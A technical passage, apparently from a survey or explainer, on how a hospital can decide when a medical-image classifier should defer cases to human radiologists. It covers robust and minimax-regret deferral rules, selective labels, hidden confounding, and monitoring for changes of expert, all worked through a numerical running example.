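Minimax regret also picks B and C, with a regret of 0.03. By the guarantee explained in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), no other rule could beat this one by more than three percentage points, whichever of the hospital's two experts is on duty. Over 10,000 cases, that is at most 300 avoidable errors.

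The two criteria lead to different choices once expert 3, who is right on 65% of cases in every group, is added. Deferring B and C gives 83% accuracy with expert 3, so the minimax choice is again never to defer. But 83% is only three points below the best possible with expert 3, so the minimax regret choice is still to defer B and C. A marginal rule that weighted the three experts equally would defer only C, because their average accuracy of 73% on both B and C is higher than the model's on C but not on B.

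Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, describe the same difference for software agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. If some partners make a good result impossible, worst-case training on the score may concentrate on them, and the agent may learn nothing. These partners don't affect worst-case regret, because the agent couldn't have done better with them. Villin and colleagues prefer the score when falling below some level is unacceptable, and give casualties in surgery as an example.

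Weak experts can still affect the choice when rules are compared by regret. If expert 3 were right on less than 60% of every group, deferring B and C would have a regret above five points, and never deferring would have the smallest worst-case regret.

Minimax regret is less sensitive than accuracy to how the hospital builds the uncertainty set. For a choice between two treatments, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that the minimax-regret rule without randomisation picks the treatment whose best and worst possible gains over the other add up to more than zero. If each group has its own uncertainty set, the same test works for each group. The expert's lead over the model is between −15 and +20 points on B, and between −10 and +25 on C. Both sums are positive, so the hospital should defer both groups to the expert. On A the lead is −5 points with either expert, so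 the model should keep that group.

| Possible experts | Minimax rule | Minimax-regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 | defer B and C (88% at worst) | defer B and C (regret 3 points) |
| Experts 1, 2 and 3 | defer nothing (86%) | defer B and C (3 points) |
| Lowest and highest accuracy of experts 1 and 2 in each group separately | defer nothing (86%) | defer B and C (5 points) |

### Deferring some cases by lot

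A hospital can lower its worst regret a little further by randomising. Suppose it expects expert 1 or 2, defers every case in C, and defers each case in B with probability q. The regret is 0.06 − 0.04q with expert 1 and 0.03q with expert 2. The two regrets are equal at q = 6/7, where they are about 0.026 instead of 0.03. No other mixture of rules does better.

The gain is less than half a point, so the hospital has little reason to randomise. Randomising also lowers team accuracy with expert 1 from 88% to 87.4%, which leaves a hospital that cares about the lowest accuracy worse off. Two patients with the same kind of image would also get different deciders by chance. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, limits his analysis to policies without randomisation, because in high-stakes work randomised policies can be impossible to implement or unwelcome to the person responsible.

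### Shifts in the rota

The hospital often knows who its experts are and roughly how often each works. Suppose it expects expert 1 on 80% of cases and expert 2 on the rest. The rule tailored to expert 1, which defers only B, then averages 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.886. Deferring B and C gives 0.88 with either expert, so the tailored rule is slightly better on average.

If expert 1's share could fall to 60%, the tailored rule's worst-case average is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.872, and the distributionally robust rule is to defer B and C. If her share could fall only to 75%, the tailored rule's worst-case average is 0.8825, and it remains the robust choice. The robust choice changes when the lowest share the hospital considers possible is about 71%.

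Collecting more data doesn't remove this problem. Mohri and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data from every source, a model trained on the recorded mix can do worse than the robust one by a fixed amount on some future mix. Likewise, if expert 1 supplied 80% of a hospital's past readings, a rule fitted to all of them would defer only B, and a million more readings in the same proportions wouldn't change that.

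### A training loop

In real images the groups aren't labelled, so the designer has to train a network against the worst case. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a procedure for groups of cases that carries over to experts. The safest version for a hospital keeps the classifier frozen and trains only the deferral rule:

1. Give each expert j in the set a starting weight λ_j, such as an equal share.
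2. Run the current rule on a batch of cases and work out the team's error rate with each expert, L_j.
3. Multiply each λ_j by exp(η · L_j), then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The step size η controls how quickly they move.
4. Adjust the rule to lower the sum over experts of λ_j times the training loss for expert j.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 can use the training loss from Narasimhan and colleagues' method for a frozen classifier, computed once per expert. For the distributionally robust rule, the designer moves the weights back to the nearest allowed shares after step 3. For minimax regret, step 3 uses L_j minus the error rate of a rule tailored to expert j, so the designer must first fit a tailored rule for every expert. Villin and colleagues warn that the equivalent step takes a lot of computation as the number of partners grows.

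Suppose the weights start at 80% for expert 1 and 20% for expert 2, η is 5, and step 4 always finds the best rule for the current weights. At first, the best rule is to defer only B, which gives an error rate of 10% with expert 1 and 17% with expert 2. Expert 1's weight falls to 74% after one round and 67% after two. At 67%, deferring both B and C has the lower weighted error. This rule has a 12% error rate with either expert, so the weights stop moving and the loop has found the minimax rule.

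With regret in step 3, the loop doesn't settle. Deferring B and C has a regret of two points with expert 1 and three with expert 2, so expert 1's weight keeps falling. Once it drops below 43%, the best rule keeps B, which has a regret of six points with expert 1 and none with expert 2, so expert 1's weight rises again. Over a long run, the loop defers B in six rounds out of seven, the same proportion as the randomised rule above. The last version of the network is therefore not a reliable choice, and Villin and colleagues' algorithm instead returns a version drawn at random from the whole run. A hospital that wants a fixed rule can save several versions and choose the one with the smallest worst regret on validation data.

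The loop can also neglect experts who aren't the worst. Villin and colleagues trained an agent to play three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The worst partner always defected, so training on the worst score gave the agent almost no practice with cooperative partners, and it never learned to respond to them. In a later experiment, they reserved 5% of the training for randomly chosen partners. A deferral loop could likewise keep a minimum weight on each expert.

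Overfitting is a bigger danger for worst-case training than for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network could fit all its training cases almost perfectly, which left no worst group to reweight. On photographs of celebrities, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary and worst-group training. When they stopped training early, it was 25.0% with ordinary training and 88.3% with worst-group training. A deferral network could fail in the same way if each expert had read different images, because it could memorise who was right on each image. If all the experts read the same images, the network can't fit them all where they disagree.

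Experts with few readings need extra weight in training. Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the loss of a group with n training cases, where C is a constant the designer tunes. On bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. If each expert were treated as a group, the correction would direct more training to those with the fewest readings.

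### How large to make the set

Collaboration becomes impossible when the set of possible experts leaves out almost nobody. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules for combining calibrated probabilities from people and algorithms into one answer to a yes-or-no question. They prove that any rule that never does worse than the least accurate participant must essentially always follow the same participant, except when another participant is completely certain.

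Confidence deferral has no such guarantee either. An expert might be right on every case in A but only guess on B and C. She would then be right on 80% of all cases, and the model on 86%. With a threshold of 0.85, the model keeps A and sends her the rest, so the team is right on 0.57 + 0.20 = 77%, less than either of them alone. According to Peng and colleagues, a guarantee needs some knowledge of how the participants' predictions relate to each other, or an assumption that they are independent. In deferral, a smaller uncertainty set can supply that knowledge.

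Requiring competence can shrink the set of possible experts. *ROTATE* (2025) trains agents against the competent teammates with whom they have the highest regret. A hospital could require a new radiologist to pass a test on cases from B and C. If the test showed that she averages at least 77.5% on the two groups together, deferring both groups to her would give at least 88%, however her errors divide between them. The hospital would then have a joint uncertainty set without naming any expert.

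Sturt reports a similar effect in a numerical example about which products a shop should stock. The problem was overly cautious, but became useful after removing the possibilities in which the shop's past choices had been far from the best, meaning that very good results were available. For the minimax deferral rule, the possibilities to remove are instead experts who are weak everywhere.

Sampling error makes the set of possible experts larger. Suppose experts 1 and 2 have each read 1,000 cases, about 200 of them from each of B and C, and the hospital prepares for accuracies two standard errors below the estimates. If it lowers each group's accuracy separately, deferring B and C gives 86.0% at worst, no better than the model. If it lowers the average over both groups instead, the worst case is 86.5%, because both estimates are unlikely to be that much too high at once. If each expert has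 read only 100 cases, the worst case falls to 83% even when the hospital uses the average, so the minimax rule never defers and the hospital gives up the accuracy its experts could have added.

Even one permanent expert may need more than one entry in the set, because her accuracy can change over time. Mou and colleagues found nine annotators of CIFAR-10H photographs who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions. If expert 1 lost ten points on every group, she would still beat the model on group B and no other, so her tailored rule would remain the best, with 88% accuracy. A drop of this size could change which rule is best only where the expert's lead over the model is small.

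The set doesn't have to contain the exact person who arrives. Villin and colleagues prove that a worst-case guarantee weakens only gradually as new partners differ more from those in training. In deferral, if a newcomer's accuracy is within ε of a listed expert's on every deferred group, team accuracy differs by at most ε times the share of cases deferred. Someone within five points of expert 1 on B and C would give at least 0.88 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.86. For a large staff, it seems sensible to follow Mohri and colleagues' suggestion for phones, which is to use clusters of similar users instead of treating each user separately. A hospital with forty readers could list a few typical patterns of skill.

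### What caution costs

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, argue that worst-case methods for choosing treatments are often too conservative to be very useful. The example partly supports this. If expert 1 stays, deferring both B and C instead of only B causes 200 more errors per 10,000 cases and gives her 2,000 more images to read. But if expert 2 replaces her, the cautious rule is five points better than the one tailored to expert 1.

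If the hospital applies a penalty c to each deferral to account for the extra reading, the cautious rule is worth 0.88 − 0.4c in the worst case. If c is above 0.05, never deferring has the better worst case.

The objection is much stronger against the separate set. Never deferring does four points worse than the best rule for expert 1 and five points worse than the best rule for expert 2. A hospital that combines every expert's worst results will usually conclude that it shouldn't consult anyone, even if each expert would help.

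Evidence from other problems suggests that the cost in average accuracy can be small. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with worst-group training on three tasks, choosing the settings for both on validation data:

| Task | Average, ordinary | Average, worst-group | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
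| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The worst group's accuracy rose by 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. Deferral is unlikely to allow such a favourable trade-off. A classifier can learn to recognise birds on any background, so improving one group needn't make another much worse. But Experts 1 and 2 need opposite decisions on both B and C, so no rule can get more than 88% with both, however it is trained.

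Villin and colleagues' experiments involve a similar conflict, because different partners call for different behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained for the best average over nine partners had an average score of 8.54 and a lowest score of 2.00. Training for the worst score raised the lowest to 3.00 but cut the average to 7.69. The resulting agent also had a worst regret of 9.00, compared with 5.50 for an agent that played at random. Training to minimise regret was a better compromise, with an average of 8.23, a lowest score of 2.26 and a worst regret of 3.79.

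In a two-player cooking game, worst-score training also produced a higher average score, 267 points compared with 210 for an agent trained on an even mix of the same partners. Worst-score training can't have this advantage in general, because the average was taken over the same even mix that the second agent trained on. The second agent probably hadn't finished learning within the training allowed. The prisoner's dilemma is a cleaner test because the researchers could calculate everything exactly.

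Worst-case training loses the least accuracy when the experts share their strengths. Suppose the alternative to expert 1 is a colleague who is right on 90% of A, 85% of B and 65% of C. Both experts beat the model only on B. The minimax rule is then the same as the rule tailored to expert 1, and its accuracy is 90% when she is on duty and 88% when her colleague is. A confidence threshold of 0.85 would give 88% and 87%, and would send them twice as many images.

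## When past decisions do not reveal how accurate a reviewer is

A hospital can shrink its set of possible experts by collecting more readings, provided it can check which readings were right. In the running example, it can, because every image has a reference label. In many workplaces, the correct answer is known only from what happens afterwards, and that depends on the expert's decision. If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have offended if released. This is called the selective labels problem, and logging more decisions of the same kind doesn't solve it.

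### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County that receives over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which cases to investigate. The data show whether authorities placed a child outside the home within 730 days, but only for the cases they investigated. A model trained on these outcomes learns the risk among children whom a worker already considered at risk, which may differ from the risk among all reported children.

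The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to cases with known outcomes that resemble the cases whose outcomes are missing. It fails when no such cases exist. For example, if every worker would screen out a certain kind of call, the data will never include outcomes for those calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that existing methods for learning to defer don't directly apply to such calls, because nobody can assess how accurate either the human or the machine is on them.

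Suppose the hospital had no reference labels and could check a reading only by biopsy, which patients get only when expert 1 reports a suspected tumour. Out of 1,000 images from group B, she reports a tumour in 300, and biopsies confirm 285 of them. The other 700 patients get no biopsy. Her accuracy on group B is 28.5% if she was wrong about all 700 and 98.5% if she was right about all of them. Collecting more images would not narrow this range if the proportions stayed the same.

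The hospital can narrow the range by looking only at the images on which she and the model disagree, because only those affect her lead over the model. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) uses this idea to compare human decisions with an algorithm's. Suppose they disagree on 130 of the biopsied images and 120 of the images she cleared. On the 130 biopsied images, she was right on 120 and the model on 10, so her lead is 110 images. On the 120 cleared images, her lead could be anywhere between −120 and +120. Her lead over all 1,000 images is therefore between −1 and +23 percentage points. Deferring group B is right if she was correct on more than 5 of the 120 disputed images she cleared, and following up a random sample of those patients would probably show whether she was.

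Differences between experts can also fill in missing outcomes. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues that relied on courts assigning cases at random to judges of differing leniency. Defendants released by lenient judges gave some indication of what would have happened to similar defendants jailed by strict judges. If one radiologist orders biopsies for 30% of patients and another for 40%, including everyone the first would have chosen, biopsies of the extra 10% will find some tumours the first would have missed, though the remaining 60% still have no outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) extends this setting to more than two labels.

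De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the experts' decision as correct in cases where the experts almost always agree. They did this for calls with less than a 5% estimated chance of investigation. In a partly simulated version of the hotline data, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on calls that workers had confidently and correctly screened out. Adding those calls to the training data helped, but in the real data overall performance hardly changed.

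Adding cases that use the expert's decisions as labels can improve a classifier, but it can't show whether to defer to the expert, because the expert is right by definition on every added case. A panel that labels images regardless of what the expert decided avoids this problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) puts tasks with human-annotated labels in a separate category for this reason.

### Facts that only the expert knows

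Experts also use information that isn't in the data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares judges' written justifications with court records from Harris County. One judge granted a personal bond partly because the defendant had been in custody in another jurisdiction, which the data didn't show. Other decisions depended on details that came up at the hearing.

Such facts distort comparisons when they influence both the decision and the outcome, a problem called unmeasured confounding. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who seem, at the bedside, likely to benefit. If the records leave out that impression, the drug will look more effective than it would be if everyone took it. According to *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), the effect of a decision then generally cannot be determined from the recorded variables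 without further assumptions. When selective labels and hidden information occur together, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible values.

### Bounding the hidden influence

Gao and Yin add an assumption about how strong the hidden influence can be. They study treatment decisions, where the data include the outcome of the treatment a patient received but not the outcomes of the alternatives. The experts' average result is therefore known, but the data don't show how an algorithm would have done with the same patients, so a hospital still can't tell which cases to defer.

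Let q be the chance that a patient gets the drug, given the recorded information, and p the chance given the hidden information too. The method assumes

1/Γ ≤ [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)] ≤ Γ

The sensitivity parameter Γ limits how far hidden information can shift the odds of treatment. At Γ = 1, hidden information has no effect on the odds. At Γ = 4, if half of the patients with the same records get the drug, any one patient's true chance of getting it lies between 20% and 80%.

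Gao and Yin illustrate this with two equally common types of patient whose records look the same. Giving the drug has a benefit of 2 for the first type and 0 for the second, while withholding it has a benefit of 0 and 1 respectively (signs are reversed here so that higher is better). Doctors can partly tell the types apart, and they treat 80% of the first and 20% of the second. Their average benefit is 1.2, compared with 1.0 for treating everyone and 0.5 for treating nobody, so the system should defer to the doctors.

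The records suggest otherwise. Among treated patients, 80% are of the first type, so their average benefit is 1.6, which makes treating everyone look better than deferring. The method instead calculates the lowest benefit that Γ allows. It may count each treated patient who got no benefit up to Γ times as heavily as one who did, so the lowest average is 0.8 × 2 / (0.8 + 0.2 × Γ):

| Assumed Γ | Lowest benefit of treating everyone | Doctors' benefit | Decision |
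|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.20 | treat everyone (wrong) |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.20 | treat everyone (wrong) |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.20 | defer |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.20 | defer |

The true value here is 4, and any assumed value above about 2.7 leads to the right decision. A hospital that assumed 2 would have allowed for hidden information but still made the wrong decision.

With many kinds of patient, the method trains a treatment policy and a deferral rule together. The designer names a baseline policy, such as never treating, and the objective is to

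maximise [minimum over the hidden influences Γ allows of (team's average benefit − baseline's average benefit)]

Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the weights under which the current policy and rule perform worst. This requires only sorting the records and finding a cut-off, with records on one side getting the lowest allowed weight and the rest getting the highest. The second step adjusts the policy and rule to do better under those weights.

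### What the guarantee covers

Copying the baseline and never deferring gives a gain of zero, so the best worst-case gain can't be negative. Gao and Yin prove that if the calculated gain exceeds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of records grows, then with high probability the team does better than the baseline. To claim an improvement over the existing experts too, the hospital has to repeat the calculation with their average result in place of the baseline's.

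The proof requires Γ to be large enough to cover the true influence of the hidden information, and no one can confirm that from the data. Gao and Yin suggest using the recorded variables as a guide. If adding a patient's age to the other recorded variables moves the chance of treatment from 50% to 60%, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5. A designer who thinks the hidden information matters about as much as age could start with Γ = 1.5, though a bedside examination may matter far more than any recorded variable.

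In a simulation with a true Γ of about 12, when the assumed value was close to the true one, the method clearly improved on a policy of never treating. The human-algorithm team also did better than the simulated humans alone, whereas a robust algorithm that couldn't defer almost never did. In a second simulation, the three humans had Γ values of about 3, 12 and 55. When the designer assumed a value of 3 for all of them, no method improved on the baseline.

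Two further tests used real records with simulated experts, whose Γ values were about 1.1, 1.1 and 2.7:

- The loan data contained 10,459 applications. A method that ignored hidden information still improved on the baseline.
- The stroke data came from a trial comparing aspirin with aspirin plus heparin, and the test used about 7,300 of its patients. Here the method that ignored hidden information didn't improve on the baseline consistently.

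Gao and Yin's method did best on both when it used the correct values of Γ. Assuming a Γ of 2.7 for all three experts reduced the gain but kept it positive, so overestimating Γ seems safer than underestimating it. The last test used labels from five people who had judged whether sentences were scientific. Gao and Yin created the hidden influence by deleting the records with the most extreme outcomes, and their method did best over a wide range of assumed Γ values.

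The design of these tests favours deferral. In the first simulation, the hidden variable was whether treatment would help the patient, which is what a doctor would want to know. Real doctors' private knowledge may be less useful, or may mislead them. *Man and machine* suggests that judges also respond to irrelevant signals. The method would detect this, because poor decisions lower the experts' recorded results, but the gain from deferring would be smaller.

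The method doesn't protect against a change of expert, because it uses past experts' results to estimate the benefit of deferring and assumes that future experts will do as well. A personalised version gives each expert a separate Γ and chooses which expert to consult. This helped when the simulated experts differed, but it needs past decisions from each expert.

### Private knowledge that a deferral rule can't use

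Even if the hospital knew exactly how often expert 1 is right on each kind of image, information that only she has would still limit the deferral rule. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) write x for the information the system has and z for what only the human knows. The rule must decide from x alone, before the human has looked at the case, so it can at best use e(x), her average accuracy given x, taken over the possible values of z.

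Suppose a quarter of the patients in group C have an earlier scan that expert 1 can look up. She is right on 90% of these patients and on 50% of the others, which averages to her usual 60%. The model is right on 70% of both. The best rule that uses only the image keeps all of group C. A rule that also used information about earlier scans would defer the patients who have one and raise team accuracy from 90% to 91% (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.01). The same averaging can make a rule defer cases that it should keep.

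Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss disappears only if, among cases that look alike to the system, the human is always better than the model or always worse. More readings can't remove the loss, because they only make the estimate of the average more precise. In this example, though, the hospital could eliminate it by recording whether an earlier scan exists, without giving the system the scan itself.

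They also prove, more generally, that to make the best decisions, the rule needs an estimate of the human's accuracy that is calibrated finely enough to separate the cases where she beats the model from the rest. This division has to become finer as her expertise does, and eventually the estimate would contain so much of what she knows that the team might not need her.

A hospital can test whether an expert has private knowledge. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) checks whether the expert's predictions still carry information about the outcome after accounting for the recorded features. The test suggested that emergency physicians used information that a standard screening tool lacked when they decided whether to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for such knowledge among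 cases that an algorithm can't tell apart.

Passing such a test isn't enough to justify deferral. Take the images in group C to which the model gives a 70% chance of pneumonia, and suppose expert 1 is right on 60% of them whichever label is correct. When she answers "pneumonia", 78% of the patients have it, and when she answers "no pneumonia", 61% do. Her answers add information, so she would pass the test with enough cases. But she is less accurate than the model, so the system should keep these images unless it knows which patients have an earlier scan.

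Nalisnick and colleagues consider it more natural to combine the two predictions when the human has a lot of private information, because her answer then reflects some of it. In the example, combining improves the probabilities but not the decisions, because pneumonia remains the more likely label even after she answers "no pneumonia". If she also reported that she had an earlier scan, with which she is 90% accurate, the chance of pneumonia would fall to 21% and the decision would reverse. Combining also requires her to read every image, so it saves no work.

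### A person who is unsure of the AI

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a setting without deferral, in which a person combines an AI's prediction with her own estimate and makes every decision herself. She knows how accurate she is, and she can easily query the AI to learn how closely its predictions follow hers, but she doesn't know how closely they follow the truth. Byun and Wilder ask when she can be certain that she will do better with the AI than alone, for every level of AI quality she considers possible.

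If she knew the AI's quality, almost any new information in its predictions would help. Without that knowledge, and with normally distributed errors, an improvement in her average squared error is guaranteed exactly when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the truth that her own estimate leaves unexplained)

Here δ is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's prediction and the truth, and γ is the highest possible covariance between her errors and the AI's. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is at most zero, and any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, her own estimate has to leave enough of the variation unexplained. With δ = 0.3, γ can be as high as 0.18 if her estimate leaves 60% of the variation unexplained, but only 0.06 if it leaves 20% unexplained.

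The guaranteed gain shrinks quickly as the errors become more alike. If the AI's predictions and the truth both have a variance of 1, the guaranteed reduction in the first person's squared error is (0.18 − γ)², which is 0.032 at γ = 0 and 0.006 at γ = 0.1. Her squared error without the AI is 0.60.

Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations on two datasets, using OpenAI's 2025 language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. One dataset, ForecastBench, contained 7,383 human forecasts of future events. The other contained forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments.

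| | ForecastBench | Social science experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of human and model errors | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| The same, with a prompt asking for contrarian reasoning | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Squared error, best use of the human forecast alone | 0.154 | 0.00524 |
| Squared error, combined with the model | 0.154 | 0.00510 |
| Squared error, combined, with the contrarian prompt | 0.153 | 0.00490 |

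The errors were positively correlated on both tasks. Several prompts lowered the correlation, but only the contrarian prompt on the social science task made it negative. The combined error in that case was still just 6% below that of the human forecast alone.

The ForecastBench correlation may not be typical. Before rescaling, the human forecasts had a squared error of 0.514 and the model's forecasts had 0.451. If the questions had yes-or-no answers, always forecasting 50% would have given an error of 0.25. Errors that large suggest both sets of forecasts shared some basic flaw, which would raise the correlation.

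Byun and Wilder's condition on correlation doesn't apply to deferral, because one party decides each case alone and the result depends only on how often that party is right. Deferring group B to expert 1 gives 95% accuracy there even if the model would have made all of her mistakes too. Shared errors limit deferral only when the expert is weakest on the same groups of cases as the model. Deferral is guaranteed to improve accuracy only if the lowest accuracy the expert might have on the deferred cases exceeds the model's. The measured correlations don't transfer to radiology either, since they come from forecasts by language models. In the image studies described earlier, people's errors overlapped much less with a neural network's than with one another's.

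The algebra does apply to a hospital that combines answers and hires a new radiologist, because the model can be the party of known quality and the radiologist the unknown one. Under Byun and Wilder's assumptions, the condition simplifies to requiring that the new radiologist's estimates have a higher covariance with the truth than with the model's predictions. The hospital can measure her covariance with the model before it has checked any of her readings. The more closely she follows the model, the more accurate she has to be before combining their answers is sure to help.

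## Deciding whether to tailor

A hospital that can check its experts' readings can measure how tailoring compares with deferring on confidence. When expert 1 is on duty, the rule tailored to her scores 90%, against 88% for a confidence threshold of 0.85. When expert 2 is on duty, the same rule scores 83%, while the threshold still scores 88%. Whether tailoring is better overall depends on how much of the work each expert does.

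### The break-even share

Let G be the tailored rule's gain over the confidence rule with its own expert, and L its loss against the confidence rule with someone else. If the rule's own expert is on duty for a share p of cases, tailoring pays when

p · G > (1 − p) · L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L)

With G = 0.02 and L = 0.05, the break-even share is 0.05 / 0.07, or about 71%. If expert 1 covers a smaller share and the deferral rule never changes, the hospital does better with the threshold.

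A penalty for each deferral favors the tailored rule, which defers 20% of cases, over the confidence threshold, which defers 40%. At a penalty of 0.02 per deferral, the tailored rule gains 0.004 per case relative to the threshold, whichever expert is on duty. G rises to 0.024, L falls to 0.046, and the break-even share drops to 66%. The break-even share is lowest, at 57%, when the penalty is 0.05. Above that, never deferring beats the confidence threshold and becomes the alternative to compare with, so further increases in the penalty count against the tailored rule.

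L depends on who the substitute is. The colleague described earlier, like expert 1, beats the model only on group B. With this colleague as the substitute, expert 1's rule gives 88% and the threshold gives 87%, so L is −0.01 and tailoring is better at any share. If this colleague and expert 2 split the substitute work equally, L averages 0.02 and the break-even share is 50%.

The swap test described earlier estimates both numbers, but G is hard to measure because it is usually small. With 1,000 test cases, its standard error in the example is about one point, assuming that expert 1 and the model err independently within group C. If L is five points, the break-even share is 63% for a true G of three points and 83% for a true G of one point. If G is zero or negative, no share is large enough to justify tailoring. On the human tasks in the 2023 benchmark, the average gain over a confidence threshold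 was close to zero, so a hospital should measure G before doing the rest of the calculation.

### Departures and refitting

Staff changes usually come in stretches of months, so it helps to restate the condition in time. Suppose each new expert stays S months, refitting takes the first d of them, and the old rule runs meanwhile. The hospital loses L for d months and gains G for the remaining S − d. Tailoring pays when

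S − d > d · L / G

In the example, the right-hand side is 2.5d, so tailoring is worthwhile only if the expert works with her own rule for more than 2.5d months. Including the d months of refitting, she must stay for more than 3.5d months in total. If refitting takes three months, that is more than ten and a half months.

If the hospital knows that expert 1 has left, though, it can switch from the old rule to the confidence threshold the same day. Expert 2 then starts at 88% instead of 83%. The hospital loses nothing relative to the confidence rule during the months of refitting, so any stay longer than d brings some gain, before counting the cost of collecting readings.

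Now suppose nobody notices the change for m months, after which the hospital switches to the threshold and starts refitting. Tailoring pays when

(S − m − d) · G > m · L

The table assumes that every newcomer loses five points under the old rule and gains two under a new one, and that refitting takes three months.

| Length of stay | What happens at the change | Average gain over the confidence rule |
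|---|---|---|
| 24 months | threshold from the first day | +1.75 points |
| 24 months | old rule runs until the new one is ready | +1.1 points |
| 24 months | nobody notices for 6 months | 0 |
| 24 months | nobody notices for 12 months | −1.75 points |
| 12 months | threshold from the first day | +1.5 points |

Halving an expert's length of stay loses a quarter of a point, while missing a change of expert for a year loses three and a half. A department with high turnover that reliably records who is on duty is therefore in a better position to tailor than a stable department that never checks.

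The threshold is an unsafe fallback when the newcomer is weak. With Expert 3, it gets 83%, while the model alone gets 86%. A hospital that might receive someone that weak should either stop deferring until the newcomer passes a short test or use one of the robust rules.

### Noticing a change nobody announced

A rota system can load the deferral rule for a particular radiologist when they log in. Other changes leave no login record, for example when an outside company assigns a different reader or a permanent expert tires over the day.

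Mou and colleagues measured how much a system can gain by following such changes. They trained deferral rules for simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over 50 images. One rule ignored time, and others could vary with an image's position in the session. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, team accuracy was 90.4% with the rule that ignored time and 93.7% and 93.8% with the time-aware rules. For the other two annotators, the gains were about two points and one point. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero with 200 answers.

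Most of this gain came from knowing the pattern in advance. One of the time-aware rules also received feedback on whether the expert had been right on earlier deferred images, and withholding that feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern in the training data, improving performance by up to 0.58 points during a temporary 15-point drop in the expert's accuracy. A hospital that knows its radiologists get worse late in the morning can therefore build that pattern into the rule and needs monitoring mainly to detect unexpected changes.

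Monitoring can detect a change as large as the one from expert 1 to expert 2 with few checks. Expert 1's rule defers only group B, where expert 1 is right on 95% of cases and expert 2 on 60%. Suppose the hospital checks 20 deferred cases and raises an alarm if 15 or fewer are correct. The alarm goes off 95% of the time with expert 2 and 0.3% of the time with expert 1. If the department handles 10,000 images a year and verifies one deferred case in ten, 20 checks take about five weeks. Over that period the old rule makes about 50 more errors than the threshold would have. The alarm doesn't need to catch small declines, because deferring group B remains the right decision as long as the expert's accuracy there stays above the model's 75%.

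Improvements are harder to detect. Mou and colleagues note that a system observes the expert's correctness only on deferred cases, so one that rarely defers can't detect when the expert recovers. They suggest occasional deferrals to gather feedback. In the example, the hospital could send the expert 5% of group C, or 10 images in every 1,000 cases. With expert 1, this adds about one error per 1,000 cases. Nine or more correct answers out of the ten would be a good reason to look further, because expert 2 would get that many 91% of the time and expert 1 only 5%.

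### Four designs compared

The table gives team accuracy for four designs in the running example. The third estimates each expert's skill by counting correct answers on 50 readings. The fourth uses the classifier that specialised in the cases expert 1 doesn't handle.

| Design | Expert 1 | Expert 2, change unnoticed | Expert 2, change known | Expert 2, after refitting | No expert available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
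| Confidence threshold of 0.85 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| General classifier, replaceable tailored rule | 90% | 83% | 88% | 91% | 86% |
| Rule conditioned on the expert | 89.5% | 84% | 88% | 90% | 86% |
| Jointly specialised classifier | 92% | 85% | 88% | 88% | 83% |

In the "change known" column, every design falls back to deferring both B and C. "After refitting" means a new rule for the second design, 50 new readings for the third, and a new rule over the old classifier for the fourth.

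The threshold needs no readings to set up, though the hospital should check a few hundred deferred cases to confirm that its experts beat the model on them. It can also improve after the expert changes. Expert 2's best rule happens to be a threshold of 0.72, so retuning to that value would bring this design to 91% too.

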